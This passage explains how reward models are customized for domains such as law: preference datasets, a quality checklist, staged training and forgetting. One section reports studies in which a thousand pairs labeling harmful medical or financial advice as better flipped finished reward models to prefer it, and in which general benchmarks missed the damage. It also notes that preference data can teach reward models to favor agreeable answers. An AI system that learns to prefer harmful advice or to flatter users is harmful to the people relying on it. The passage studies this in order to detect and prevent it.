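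A developer can also write bad responses on purpose, for example by deleting a condition from a correct legal answer. This lets the developer control which mistakes appear, but the edits may leave a recognizable pattern. Huang and colleagues required a clear gap in quality between the two legal responses in each pair, which makes labels more reliable. But best-of-N sampling often has to choose among drafts of nearly equal quality, so a dataset also needs some close pairs with careful labels.

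Even honest human labels can give a reward model unwanted preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in every preference dataset it examined, all three of its model graders rated the preferred responses more agreeable than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on such pairs may favor agreeing with the user, which is a poor trait in an editor or a lawyer. Position bias is also common, but only in judges that see both responses at once, so it doesn't affect scalar reward models.

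### The Domain-Specific Preference set

Cheng and colleagues collected preference data without human labeling. They took 13,000 queries from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model, and had ChatGPT answer each query in four roles. The roles were an experienced researcher who speaks "rationally, logically, and rigorously" for the academy domain, a decisive and passionate corporate manager for business, a witty talk-show host for entertainment, and a poet "with infectious charm" for literature and art. Each prompt also included three sample lines for its role.

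Each query has five responses, including Alpaca's original answer. In the academy data, the researcher's response is chosen, while in the business data, the manager's is chosen and the researcher's is among the rejected. The role in the prompt determines the label, and no person or model compares the responses.

Cheng and colleagues count four pairs per query and 52,000 in total, which could mean one pair for each domain or four pairs within each domain. The second reading, under which each of the four domains has its own 52,000 pairs built from the same responses, fits the evidence better. *BAPO* (2024), which reused the data, paired each domain's response with all four alternatives, including the original Alpaca answer. The project's code repository, *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, converts the responses into pairs for one domain at a time. The published accuracies also support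 this reading, since two business models score 76.00% and 76.04%. If the 650 or so test queries give four pairs each, one pair changes the accuracy by about 0.04 points. With one pair per query, the smallest possible difference would be about 0.15 points.

The role-played responses are similar in length but not in difficulty:

| Average per response | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature and art |
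|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 145.34 | 137.48 | 143.87 | 143.78 |
| Sentences | 6.20 | 5.99 | 7.04 | 6.43 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 51.34 | 53.13 | 64.72 | 60.81 |
| Gunning Fog Index | 12.62 | 12.25 | 10.42 | 11.61 |

The Flesch score is 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word), so a higher score means easier text. One sentence in the paper's appendix has this backwards, but the rest of the paper uses the score correctly. The Gunning Fog Index, where higher means harder, gives the same order, with entertainment easiest and academy hardest. Sentence length accounts for only about three of the 13 Flesch points between entertainment and academy, so the academy text must also use longer words.

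Responses for the role with the longest answers average only 6% more words than those for the role with the shortest, so the role can't be identified from length alone. The original Alpaca answers may be an exception. The table omits them, and in the paper's example about the US economy, the original is the shortest of the five answers.

The bigger problem is that the responses differ in voice, so a reward model can sort them by their first few words. Asked about the economy, the talk-show host opens with "Well folks" and the poet with "Ah, a question of economics". When a query leaves no room for a voice, the labels are close to arbitrary. For example, one query asks for a ten-word sentence beginning with "I love". The researcher's response is "I love spending time exploring new places with my friends" and the manager's is "I love spending time with my family and close friends". The researcher's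 response is labeled as better in the academy data and worse in the business data.

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that their models learned to recognize which model wrote an answer. They trained some reward models on a fifth "domain" called normal, in which the original Alpaca answer is always chosen, so the labels reflect the answer's source rather than any profession's preferences. One LLaMA-based reward model reached 92.10% accuracy on the normal test pairs, higher than the same training method achieved in any of the four professional domains. On GPT-4-LLM, a separate dataset where GPT-4 graded answers from stronger and weaker models, its accuracy fell from 90.81% before this training to 33.05% after it, meaning it ranked about two pairs in three backward. The drop was much smaller when the model had already been trained on pairs from GPT-4-LLM.

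The same pattern is milder in the professional domains. With that recipe, the talk-show host's pairs were the easiest, at 88.29%, and the manager's were the hardest, at 78.16%. This would fit with the most distinctive voice being the easiest to spot.

Voice is part of what a domain's audience wants, since talk show viewers want jokes and journal readers want rigor. But the pairs never compare a good academic answer with a poor one. If a university prompts its policy model to write like a researcher and uses best-of-N sampling to pick from eight drafts, all eight will have the right voice, and the customized training won't have taught the reward model to tell which has the better argument.

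The dataset is still useful for comparing training methods because it has four conflicting sets of labels for the same responses and anyone can download it. Later work has used it this way without adding human judgment. For example, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) took 100 of its questions and used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the users. Accuracy on this dataset measures how well a model distinguishes the preferences ChatGPT attributed to four professions, but can't show whether a researcher would agree with them.

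### Legal pairs and the length of a refusal

A legal assistant often searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model, which should answer from those passages when they contain the answer and decline when they don't. Lawyers care about this more than tone, and Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built their preference pairs around it in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*.

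They began with 100 questions that experts had written about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each came with a reference answer and the supporting passage from a collection of 4,876. They then prepared six sets of passages for every question. Three sets each contained the supporting passage and nine distractors, which they chose at random, by keyword search or by similarity of meaning. The other three each contained ten distractors chosen in the same ways, but excluded the supporting passage and everything else from its part of the source.

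Four language models answered each question from each set of passages, giving 2,400 responses. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled whether each response attempted an answer. It then labeled the attempts for faithfulness (whether the passages support the answer), correctness (whether it reaches the same conclusion as the reference) and completeness (whether it includes the essential rule or exception).

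A fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. When the supporting passage was present, an attempt beat a refusal. Between two attempts, the more faithful one won, then the correct one, then the complete one, with the first difference deciding. When the passage was missing, a refusal beat any attempt and nothing else counted. Comparing every two responses to the same question and passages gave 3,600 comparisons. Franzone and colleagues discarded the ties, which left 1,220 pairs:

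| What decided the pair | Pairs | Average length of chosen | Average length of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering when the passage was there | 610 | 93.9 tokens | 10.6 tokens |
| Declining when the passage was missing | 347 | 11.9 tokens | 104.3 tokens |
| Faithfulness, correctness or completeness | 263 | 76.6 tokens | 78.4 tokens |

The last row combines 169 pairs on faithfulness, 56 on correctness and 38 on completeness. More than three quarters of the data therefore concern whether to answer at all, and in those pairs one response is about nine times as long as the other. If every pair followed the averages, a rule that always picked the longer response would get 64% of them right.

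Length also affects a response's score. Franzone and colleagues trained their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability that a language model gives to the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The trained model's score for a response is the logarithm of the probability it gives that response. Each additional token lowers the score, which favors short responses. On the legal pairs, they divided the score by the number of tokens, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

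To balance the lengths, they had Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, rewrite the short responses. It expanded the brief refusals among the chosen responses to two or three sentences. Where a brief refusal had been the rejected response, it wrote a confident answer from general knowledge instead, ignoring the passages. It also replaced bare rejected answers such as "No." with brief but incomplete ones. The effect on preference accuracy was large:

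| Training pairs | Ministral-8B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Legal, original lengths | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| General | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Legal, original lengths, plus general | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Legal, length-balanced | 81.8% | 81.1% |
| Legal, length-balanced, plus general | 84.9% | 81.4% |

The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench, which tests whether answers on nonlegal topics stay faithful to supplied text. Training Ministral-8B on the original legal pairs added 2.6 points, training on the length-balanced pairs added 22.5, and training on the length-balanced and general pairs together added 25.6. The general pairs alone helped more than the original legal pairs, even on a legal test.

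However, Franzone and colleagues balanced the test pairs too. The accuracies in the table come from the second version of their benchmark, for which Ministral-8B rewrote test responses with the same instructions as the training responses, so a model trained on the rewritten pairs could gain accuracy by learning to recognize the rewriting. On the 156 test pairs alone, the accuracy of the model with the best training mix rose from 56.4% to 91.7%. Given the combined figures, this implies a much smaller rise on the 124 development pairs, from about 63% to 77%. The list of compute use includes rewriting for the training and test pairs but not for the development pairs, which may explain the difference.

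In the original data, a refusal was the rejected answer in 610 pairs and the chosen answer in 347. The rewriting replaced most of the rejected refusals with invented answers, so most of the remaining refusals were chosen answers. A reward model trained on this version sees few examples that would teach it to penalize a legal assistant for declining a question it could have answered. The new rejected answers also all came from one small model, while the chosen answers they were paired with came from the original four models, so a reward model could learn to spot the rejected answer by its style.

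Tests without any rewriting suggest that the models did learn something, though less than the table implies. On 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes, training raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it had favored "Yes" almost every time. On 117 US bar exam questions, it gained 4.3 points, which is too small to mean much. Two Qwen models gained less than three points on each test.

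The sample is also effectively smaller than it looks, because the 1,220 pairs come from only 100 questions. Franzone and colleagues split the data by question, with 80 for training, 10 for development and 10 for testing, which correctly keeps versions of one question from appearing in both training and testing. But the 280 pairs behind the main results come from just 20 questions. The published margins of about five points treat every pair as independent, so they understate the uncertainty.

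No lawyer checked the labels, but experts had written the questions and reference answers, so correctness could be judged by comparing each response with a reference. When three other models relabeled the responses, the preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in only 1.2%. Agreement was nearly perfect on whether a response attempted an answer, but much lower on faithfulness. The models agreed on faithfulness 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of (84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) = 0.38. Faithfulness is also the label that most needs a lawyer's review, since even when all four models agree, they could all have misread a statute in the same way.

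### A checklist for judging a dataset

These checks apply equally to a public dataset and to one that a developer has just built. Most take an afternoon.

- **Who chose?** Find out whether anyone from the domain compared the actual responses. If nobody did, ask two or three practitioners to label 100 random pairs without seeing the existing labels. At 80% agreement, the margin of error is about eight points, which is enough to expose labels that are close to arbitrary.
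- **Did the judges agree beyond chance?** Look for kappa on a random sample, separately for each quality they judged. Agreement among models counts only as evidence about models.
- **How many different prompts are there?** Count prompts as well as pairs, and make sure that all pairs from one prompt are on the same side of the split between training and testing.
- **Who wrote each side?** Tabulate how often each model, role prompt and temperature setting produced the chosen and the rejected response. Any source that appears almost entirely on one side is a shortcut.
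- **How well do crude rules do?** Measure the accuracy of always picking the longer response, the shorter one, the more agreeable one or the refusal. Then train a small model on the responses with the prompts removed. If it comes close to the full reward model, the pairs mostly teach a style.
- **Do some pairs differ only in substance?** At least part of the data should compare two responses with the right voice, format and length, where one has the better content.
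- **Does every desired behavior have an opposite?** If refusals should sometimes win, they should sometimes lose, and the prompt should determine which.
- **Is there an untouched test?** Keep some test pairs that no one has rewritten or balanced, preferably drafts from the policy model with labels from practitioners. If a repair to the training data helps only on repaired test pairs, it has not helped.
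- **Can someone trace a label later?** Store the judge's identity under a code, the date, the instructions, and the model and settings behind each response.

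## Training in three stages: base model, general preferences, customized preferences

Once a developer has a few thousand domain pairs, the next choice is which model to train on them. An ordinary language model would have to learn from those pairs both how to compare answers at all and what the domain prefers. Cheng and colleagues split the work into three stages, so that the domain pairs have less to teach:

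1. Choose a base model. It can be a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, or an instruction-tuned one, which has also trained on example answers to instructions.
2. Add a scoring layer and train the model on general preference pairs with the ranking loss. This is general fine-tuning, and it produces a general reward model.
3. Continue training that reward model on the domain's pairs, again with the ranking loss. This is customized fine-tuning.

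Only weights pass from one stage to the next. In the code for *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, the command for the third stage is nearly the same as for the second, except that it loads the saved general reward model instead of the base model. A law firm, for example, can therefore run the third stage on its own machines without access to the general training pairs and without showing its own pairs to anyone. The firm still needs some general pairs to check whether the third stage has damaged the model's general preferences. The project's command runs such tests throughout the third stage.

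### Preference model pretraining

Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced the idea in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They added a step called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on the preferences they cared about. For this step, they built millions of comparison pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on much smaller datasets of summaries, commonsense predictions and five kinds of ethical judgment.

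The extra step helped most when fine-tuning data was scarce. With 500 pairs, it clearly improved accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, though less. The forum posts had little in common with the fine-tuning tasks, so what the models learned from them about judging text apparently carried over to different tasks.

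Askell and colleagues also found that the pretraining step worked better when it taught the model to tell good texts from bad ones instead of ranking them against each other. From each pair in which text A beat text B, they made two new pairs. In one, A labeled "good" beat A labeled "bad", and in the other, B labeled "bad" beat B labeled "good". This raised accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 pairs by about five points, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs by about two. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn some of them when the new task ranks texts differently.

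Unlearning could be a bigger problem in customization, where a domain's preferences may contradict general ones by design. But Cheng and colleagues used fewer than 200,000 ordinary ranked pairs in their second stage, rather than millions.

### What general fine-tuning added

Cheng and colleagues compared two base models with 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-7B is a pretrained model from Meta, and Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B after instruction tuning on the Alpaca data. The general pairs came from the Helpful and Harmless data, in which people compared answers for helpfulness in 46,000 pairs and for harmlessness in 45,000. The customized pairs were the ones ChatGPT had written in four professional roles. Both fine-tuning stages used their data once, with 64 pairs per update and a learning rate (which controls the size of each update) of 0.000001.

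To measure what the second stage contributed, they also trained each base model directly on the domain pairs:

| Domain | LLaMA, domain pairs only | LLaMA, general pairs first | Alpaca, domain pairs only | Alpaca, general pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | 73.87% | 80.94% | 75.30% | 79.24% |
| Business | 72.33% | 78.16% | 71.46% | 73.81% |
| Entertainment | 85.27% | 88.29% | 85.00% | 86.93% |
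| Literature and art | 80.11% | 84.91% | 79.88% | 81.43% |
| Average | 77.89% | 83.07% | 77.91% | 80.35% |

General fine-tuning raised the average by 5.2 points with LLaMA, which removed nearly a quarter of its errors, and by 2.4 points with Alpaca. Academy and business, the two hardest domains, gained the most with both base models.

The second stage also supplied almost all of the general preferences. LLaMA models trained only on domain pairs chose the more helpful or harmless answer 46% to 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. Models that went through general fine-tuning first did so 70% to 74% of the time, even after the third stage.

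The gain in domain accuracy is harder to interpret, because the staged models also trained for longer. The general pairs add about 1,400 updates to the roughly 770 from the domain pairs (assuming four pairs per query for each domain). Cheng and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on domain pairs alone for the same number of updates, so part of the gain may come from extra training in scoring. But LLaMA's average fell slightly, to 82.16%, when they added two more general datasets to the second stage, so more training doesn't always help.

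The experiment also covers only one model size and synthetic domain preferences, and the results appear to come from one run per setting. Cheng and colleagues didn't use the reward models to select responses or train a policy model, so five more points of accuracy might not produce better answers.

Anyone repeating the work should also check the settings, because it isn't clear which ones produced the published results. The paper gives the same learning rate and batch size for both fine-tuning stages, but the published command for the third stage uses a tenth of the learning rate and 256 pairs per update instead of 64. That means a quarter as many updates, each about a tenth as large. With those settings, the model would probably learn less about the domain and lose less of the general preferences.

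### Pretrained or instruction-tuned base

After general fine-tuning, Alpaca scored 70.88% on helpfulness and 71.32% on harmlessness, compared with 73.00% and 72.53% for LLaMA, and it fell further behind in the domains. Cheng and colleagues had expected Alpaca to be the better base because it had already been trained to follow instructions. They suspect that it had overfitted to the answers in its instruction data, and they warn that instruction tuning may harm reward models in general.

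The paper's results only partly support the idea that overfitting made Alpaca a worse starting point. If it had, Alpaca should also have done worse when trained directly on the domain pairs, but the two bases tied. The rejected answer in each domain pair is always the original answer that Alpaca had learned to imitate. This could have made the domain pairs easier or harder for Alpaca, but it can't explain the gap on the Helpful and Harmless tests, which don't use those answers.

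A more direct test points the other way. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same preference data and tried ten learning rates for each. They scored the results on RewardBench, a public test of about 3,000 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. Tulu 3 is an openly documented model whose developers released a copy after each step of its training, so the effect of each step is visible:

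| Starting model | Training after pretraining | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 64.7% | 72.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B, first release | Example answers | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B, second release | The same, then preference pairs | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final release | The same, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta's own post-training | 84.6% | 83.2% |

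Instruction tuning on example answers raised the overall score by 11.3 points. Later training on preferences and checkable tasks lowered it by four points, mostly by reducing reasoning scores. The best starting point may therefore be an instruction-tuned model that hasn't yet been optimized for preferences, if its developers have released one. But the final release still scored more than seven points higher than the pretrained model.

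Differences in the amount of preference data may explain part of the disagreement. Ahrabian and colleagues used only about 7,000 pairs, so what the base model already knew mattered a great deal. Cheng and colleagues used at least 91,000 pairs in the second stage. On two general test sets not in the training data, their Alpaca-based model was ahead early in training, but the LLaMA-based one caught up later. Instruction tuning may therefore provide a head start that matters less as the preference data grows. Instruction data has also improved a lot since Alpaca.

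Current practice favors instruction-tuned bases even with very large preference datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a family of open reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, and its Llama versions all start from Meta's Instruct models. This shows that instruction tuning doesn't inevitably lead to overfitting, but not that instruction-tuned bases are better, because the paper doesn't compare them with pretrained ones. Ahrabian and colleagues' experiment is closer to the situation of a developer with a few thousand pairs, and it clearly favors an instruction-tuned base.

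The model family matters too. In a comparison of 40 chat models, Ahrabian and colleagues found that replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did consistently well. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but trying two or three families is still an easy experiment.

### A much larger second stage

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, returned to preference model pretraining on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using the votes as labels. They then fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on three ordinary preference datasets of different sizes, both with and without the forum training. The table gives the average gain from the forum training across the 18 reward model tests they report:

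| Pairs in the later fine-tuning | Gain, 7B model | Gain, 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| About 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| About 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

The gains were largest with the smallest dataset, as in 2021, which is encouraging for customization. However, the later datasets contain general preferences, so the experiment doesn't test a domain whose preferences contradict general ones.

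The gains also depended on what the test measured. With 7,000 pairs, the 7B model gained 8.4 points on reasoning and 7.7 on spotting answers that are well written but wrong. On three tests of more subjective preferences, it gained 2.7 points on one, gained 1.6 on another and lost 0.1 on the third. Adding more forum pairs didn't steadily improve subjective judgments at any model size. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the annotators liked longer or more heavily formatted answers, while the forum training had made the models less sensitive to style. A large second stage may therefore help a tax adviser, whose answers can be right or wrong, more than it helps a poetry magazine.

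The preference data in the second stage doesn't need to resemble the target domain. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone, and it scored 83.3% on RewardBench, compared with 84.4% for a model trained on the whole site. The source still mattered, since training on the same number of pairs gave 77.0% with Reddit data and 69.0% with Quora data. Franzone and colleagues similarly found that training only on pairs about nonlegal topics improved legal judging.

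Unlike the 2023 experiment, this study also checked the answers that the reward models selected. A 7B policy model wrote 64 responses to each prompt in Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and the reward model picked one. Another language model then graded the picks. The forum training raised the score from 65.9 to 70.3 with 7,000 fine-tuning pairs, and from 72.4 to 74.6 with 800,000 pairs. For the 72B models with 7,000 pairs, the gain was only 1.2 points.

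Other recent work changes what the stages contain. *MSRL* (2026) trains generative reward models to judge answers about images, first using preferences about text, then a transfer stage, and finally image data. Removing the transfer stage lowered accuracy by 1.6% to 2.6%. Once the model had learned to judge text, additional image data helped less and less. *GRAM* (2025) first trains the model to write two responses to each prompt, which requires no preference labels, and then trains it to choose between responses.

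### Starting from a finished reward model

Few organizations could assemble 15 million pairs, but others can download a reward model trained on even more. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are the obvious candidates. They were trained on 26 million pairs, nearly 300 times as many as Cheng and colleagues took from Helpful and Harmless, and have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues cut every text to 512 tokens, but the Skywork models were trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, a limit that a legal domain in particular needs.

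Selecting pairs as carefully would be even harder than collecting as many. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the initial reward model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to train an 8B model that beat the previous best open reward model, a 70B model. A developer who builds a second stage from whatever public data is available could therefore use a lot of computing time for little improvement.

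Developers already use these models as they are. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score responses in reinforcement learning instead of building a new reward model. When the prompts came from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward model had trouble scoring responses reliably, and the policy model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. A domain whose prompts cause the same problem is a good candidate for a third stage.

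Tests by Huang and colleagues allow a rough comparison, in law, between skipping the second stage and skipping the third. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B skipped the third, since it had no specifically legal training. It scored about five points higher than a scalar model that skipped the second, which they trained from the same base on legal pairs alone. The general model was better at understanding, analysis, decision and writing, by 2.7 to 11.7 points. The legal model was better only on knowledge, by 1.3 points.

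So a developer who can use only one of the two stages may do better with good general training than with mediocre domain training. The comparison is lopsided, however, because the general model had hundreds of times more data. Huang and colleagues didn't report continuing to train the Skywork model on the legal pairs, which would be the most useful experiment.

A finished reward model can technically go through a third stage of training. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes an earlier example, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, whose developers took an older Skywork reward model and gave it a new scoring layer that combines several qualities. It scored 73.9% on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, compared with 73.1% for the original. The developers wanted to improve the model's general judgments, not fit it to a domain.

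*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* comes closer to customization. To study how reward models go wrong, Puri and Prakash trained two Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 1,000 pairs from a single field, with harmful medical or financial advice labeled as the better answer. They used rank-32 adapters, a learning rate of 0.00001 and about 60 updates. The original models had preferred the sound advice in every test pair, but the retrained ones preferred the harmful advice in 88% to 98% of them, including in fields they had not trained on. A thousand pairs from one field can evidently change a finished reward model a great deal, even in its judgments about other fields.

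There is good evidence for starting with a strong general reward model, but much less on how well it then adapts to a real domain. A sensible first step is to test the open model on the domain's pairs without any training, since it may already be good enough. If it isn't, the developer can train both the open model and its instruction-tuned base on the domain pairs, then compare them to see whether the open model's general preference training helps. The third stage should start with a low learning rate and stop early if necessary. Ahrabian and colleagues saved their models every 20 updates and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. With only 60 updates in total, a developer would want to save more often and check both general and domain pairs each time.

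## Keeping general and safety preferences while customizing

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash reversed the judgments of two reward models by training them on pairs that labeled harmful advice as the better answer. Training the models on pairs that contained nothing harmful also made them worse at distinguishing sound advice from harmful advice. No honest developer would label harmful advice as better, and a law firm's or a magazine's training pairs are much more like the harmless ones.

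### What training on politeness did

The harmless set had 1,000 medical pairs. Both responses in each pair gave sound advice, and the politer one was labeled as preferred. Before training, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the two kinds of response about equally, ranking the politer one higher in 40% of pairs, so the training taught it a new preference. Puri and Prakash then tested the trained model on 799 other pairs covering medicine, law, finance and five other areas of everyday advice. Each pair had one sound response and one that was plausible but harmful.

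| | Original model | Politeness training, adapter | Politeness training, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin of sound over harmful | 37.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation of the margins | 13.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Wrong rankings, all pairs | 0% | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| Wrong rankings, medicine | 0% | 22.2% | 40.4% |
| Wrong rankings, law | 0% | 13.0% | 33.0% |
| Wrong rankings, finance | 0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

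The Qwen version of the model showed similar damage after adapter training. Its average margin fell from 20.7 to 3.1, and it misranked 7.3% of the pairs.

Smaller margins alone don't cause errors, since dividing every score by 12 would leave every ranking unchanged. With the adapter, the Llama model's average margin shrank about twelvefold, but the standard deviation shrank only sixfold, so the average fell from 2.8 standard deviations above zero to 1.3. If the margins were normally distributed, about 9% would be below zero, which is close to the share of pairs that the model ranked wrongly. The same calculation for training all the weights gives 19%.

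A small safety margin is also easier to outweigh, because a reward model combines everything it has learned about a response into one score. A harmful answer that is a little more polite can outrank sound advice if the gap between them is three points, but politeness couldn't make up a gap of 37.

### Why the scores drew together

If we picture the final hidden state h and the scoring layer's weights w as arrows, a response's score (leaving out the constant) is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle α between them:

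r = |w| |h| cos α

Training barely changed the lengths of w and h, which stayed near 1 and 145, so the scores changed because the angle between them did. In the original Llama model, the average sound response had an angle of 77.9 degrees and a score of about 30, while the average harmful one had an angle of 92.8 degrees and a score of about −7. After politeness training with an adapter, the angles were 89.9 and 91.1 degrees, and the scores were about 0 and −3.

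The angle between the hidden states of the two responses in a pair also narrowed, from 27.6 degrees to 4.0. Two vectors of length 145 that are 27.6 degrees apart can differ in score by at most 2 × 145 × sin(13.8°) = 69 points. At 4.0 degrees, the limit is 10. The angle between hidden states averaged over the whole response narrowed only from 29 degrees to 24, so the model still represented the difference between sound and harmful advice elsewhere in the text. But the scoring layer uses only the last token, where most of the difference had disappeared.

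One detail of the experiment may have made the damage worse than it would be in ordinary customization. The politer training responses were 29% longer than the others and contained 37% more hedging words, such as "might" and "generally". The harmful responses in the test also hedged more than the sound ones, so the model may have made some of its errors because it had learned to favor hedging. On 800 pairs about open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, the harmful responses hedged slightly less than the sound ones. The model ranked only 0.1% of those pairs wrongly, although its average margin fell from 31.8 to 6.6. Real domain data also has incidental patterns like this, so ordinary customization could cause similar errors.

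The other detail is a penalty that keeps scores near zero. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, gives the usual form, which adds this amount to the loss for each pair:

c × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

Puri and Prakash set c to 0.01. If two sound responses each start with a score near 30, the penalty starts at 0.01 × 60² = 36, while the ranking loss on a near tie is about 0.7. Early training would then do more to pull scores toward zero than to teach politeness, which could explain much of the shrinkage. Settling this would require a run without the penalty. The library leaves the penalty off by default, and a developer customizing a finished reward model should probably do the same. Subtracting the model's average score from every score also centers them, without changing any ranking.

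### Why a general benchmark can miss the damage

When the training labels favored harmful advice, the gap between the scores shrank before their order reversed. After 10 of 63 updates on medical pairs, or 160 pairs, the Llama model's average margin had dropped from 37.1 to 8.3, but it still ranked 92% of the test pairs correctly. By the end of training, it ranked 88% of them incorrectly.

This reversal had little effect on the model's overall RewardBench 2 score, which fell from 83.8% to 78.5%. A version trained on harmful financial advice scored 79.0%. Both still scored higher than the original Qwen model (77.9%), so a developer choosing by overall score would pick a model that usually prefers harmful advice over one that prefers sound advice.

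This is partly because the benchmark checks only which of several responses scores highest, so margins can shrink a great deal without affecting the result. The overall score also averages six categories, which dilutes a larger drop in safety (11.0 points for the medical version and 6.6 for the financial one). In addition, the benchmark's safety questions test other kinds of harm, while Puri and Prakash conclude that their models learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than harm in general. A law firm should therefore test its reward model on pairs where the harmful response is bad legal advice, such as a wrong filing deadline, as well as on obviously dangerous requests.

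### More general data before customizing

Cheng and colleagues tried to limit forgetting by adding more general preference data to the second of their three training stages. They started with the Helpful and Harmless pairs and added GPT-4-LLM and WebGPT, a set of about 20,000 human comparisons of answers to questions. The table averages results from their appendix over the four professional domains. The "Helpful and Harmless" column is the geometric mean of the two accuracies.

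| General pairs in stage two | Stage three | Domain | Helpful and Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | Not yet run | | 72.76% | 64.02% | 90.81% |
| Helpful and Harmless | Ranking loss | 83.07% | 71.98% | 60.67% | 85.37% |
| Helpful and Harmless | With imitation loss, μ = 0.1 | 82.90% | 72.06% | 60.75% | 84.60% |
| Helpful and Harmless | With imitation loss, μ = 1 | 78.94% | 72.37% | 61.59% | 84.78% |
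| All of the general data | Not yet run | | 72.85% | 71.34% | 96.84% |
| All of the general data | Ranking loss | 82.16% | 72.38% | 67.99% | 96.54% |

Customization with the ranking loss alone lowered accuracy by less than a point on Helpful and Harmless, which the model had trained on in stage two. Accuracy fell by more than three points on WebGPT and more than five on GPT-4-LLM, which were new to the model. The talk-show host's pairs caused the largest drop, from 90.81% to 77.77% on GPT-4-LLM. A developer who tests only on general data the model has trained on could miss most of the forgetting.

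Adding general data cut the loss on GPT-4-LLM from 5.4 points to 0.3. On WebGPT it left the loss unchanged at 3.35 points, but the model started from a higher level. It also lowered domain accuracy by 0.9 points.

The benefit was clearest when the customized preferences contradicted the general ones. In the "normal" domain, GPT-4-LLM accuracy fell to 33.05% without the additional general data but ended at 78.50% with it. This is the best evidence from language reward models for any remedy, but GPT-4-LLM was itself part of the added data. More comparisons of ordinary answers may do little to protect a model's judgment of dangerous legal advice, so a developer should include safety pairs that resemble the harms the domain could produce.

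Adding data to stage two requires repeating that stage. Someone who starts from a downloaded reward model can only choose one with broad training and add general preference pairs later.

### The imitation loss

Cheng and colleagues also tried adding a next-word-prediction loss on the chosen responses, which Askell and colleagues had found to help reward models transfer to new preferences. The combined loss is

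L = L_ranking + μ L_LM

L_LM, the imitation loss, is the negative log probability that the model gives to the prompt and chosen response, and μ sets its weight. The model keeps its next-token layer alongside the scoring layer to calculate this loss. Both layers use the same hidden states, so those states have to remain useful for predicting text while they adapt to scoring it.

Cheng and colleagues recommend μ = 0.1, saying it preserves general preferences well with almost no loss of domain accuracy. Domain accuracy did fall only slightly, from 83.07% to 82.90%, but the setting did little to preserve general preferences. Accuracy on Helpful and Harmless rose by 0.08 points, far too little to distinguish from chance in single runs, and accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell by 0.8. Setting μ to 1 recovered 0.4 points on Helpful and Harmless, about half of the loss, but lowered domain accuracy by more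 than four points.

Other results in the appendix are less favorable. With Alpaca as the base model, setting μ to 1 lowered domain accuracy from 80.35% to 77.80% and harmlessness from 71.81% to 69.86%, but raised accuracy on WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM. In the "normal" domain with the LLaMA base, GPT-4-LLM accuracy fell from 33.05% without the imitation loss to 30.12% with μ = 0.1 and 23.69% with μ = 1. This is probably because the imitated text comes from the domain's own chosen responses, so it reinforces whatever is distinctive about them and carries no information about which general answers people prefer.

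Using the imitation loss in stage two instead didn't help either. The models lost less general accuracy during stage three in one case, with μ = 0.1, but they started that stage with lower general accuracy and finished lower. Their final accuracy on Helpful and Harmless was 71.77% with μ = 0.1 and 70.66% with μ = 1, compared with 71.98% without the imitation loss.

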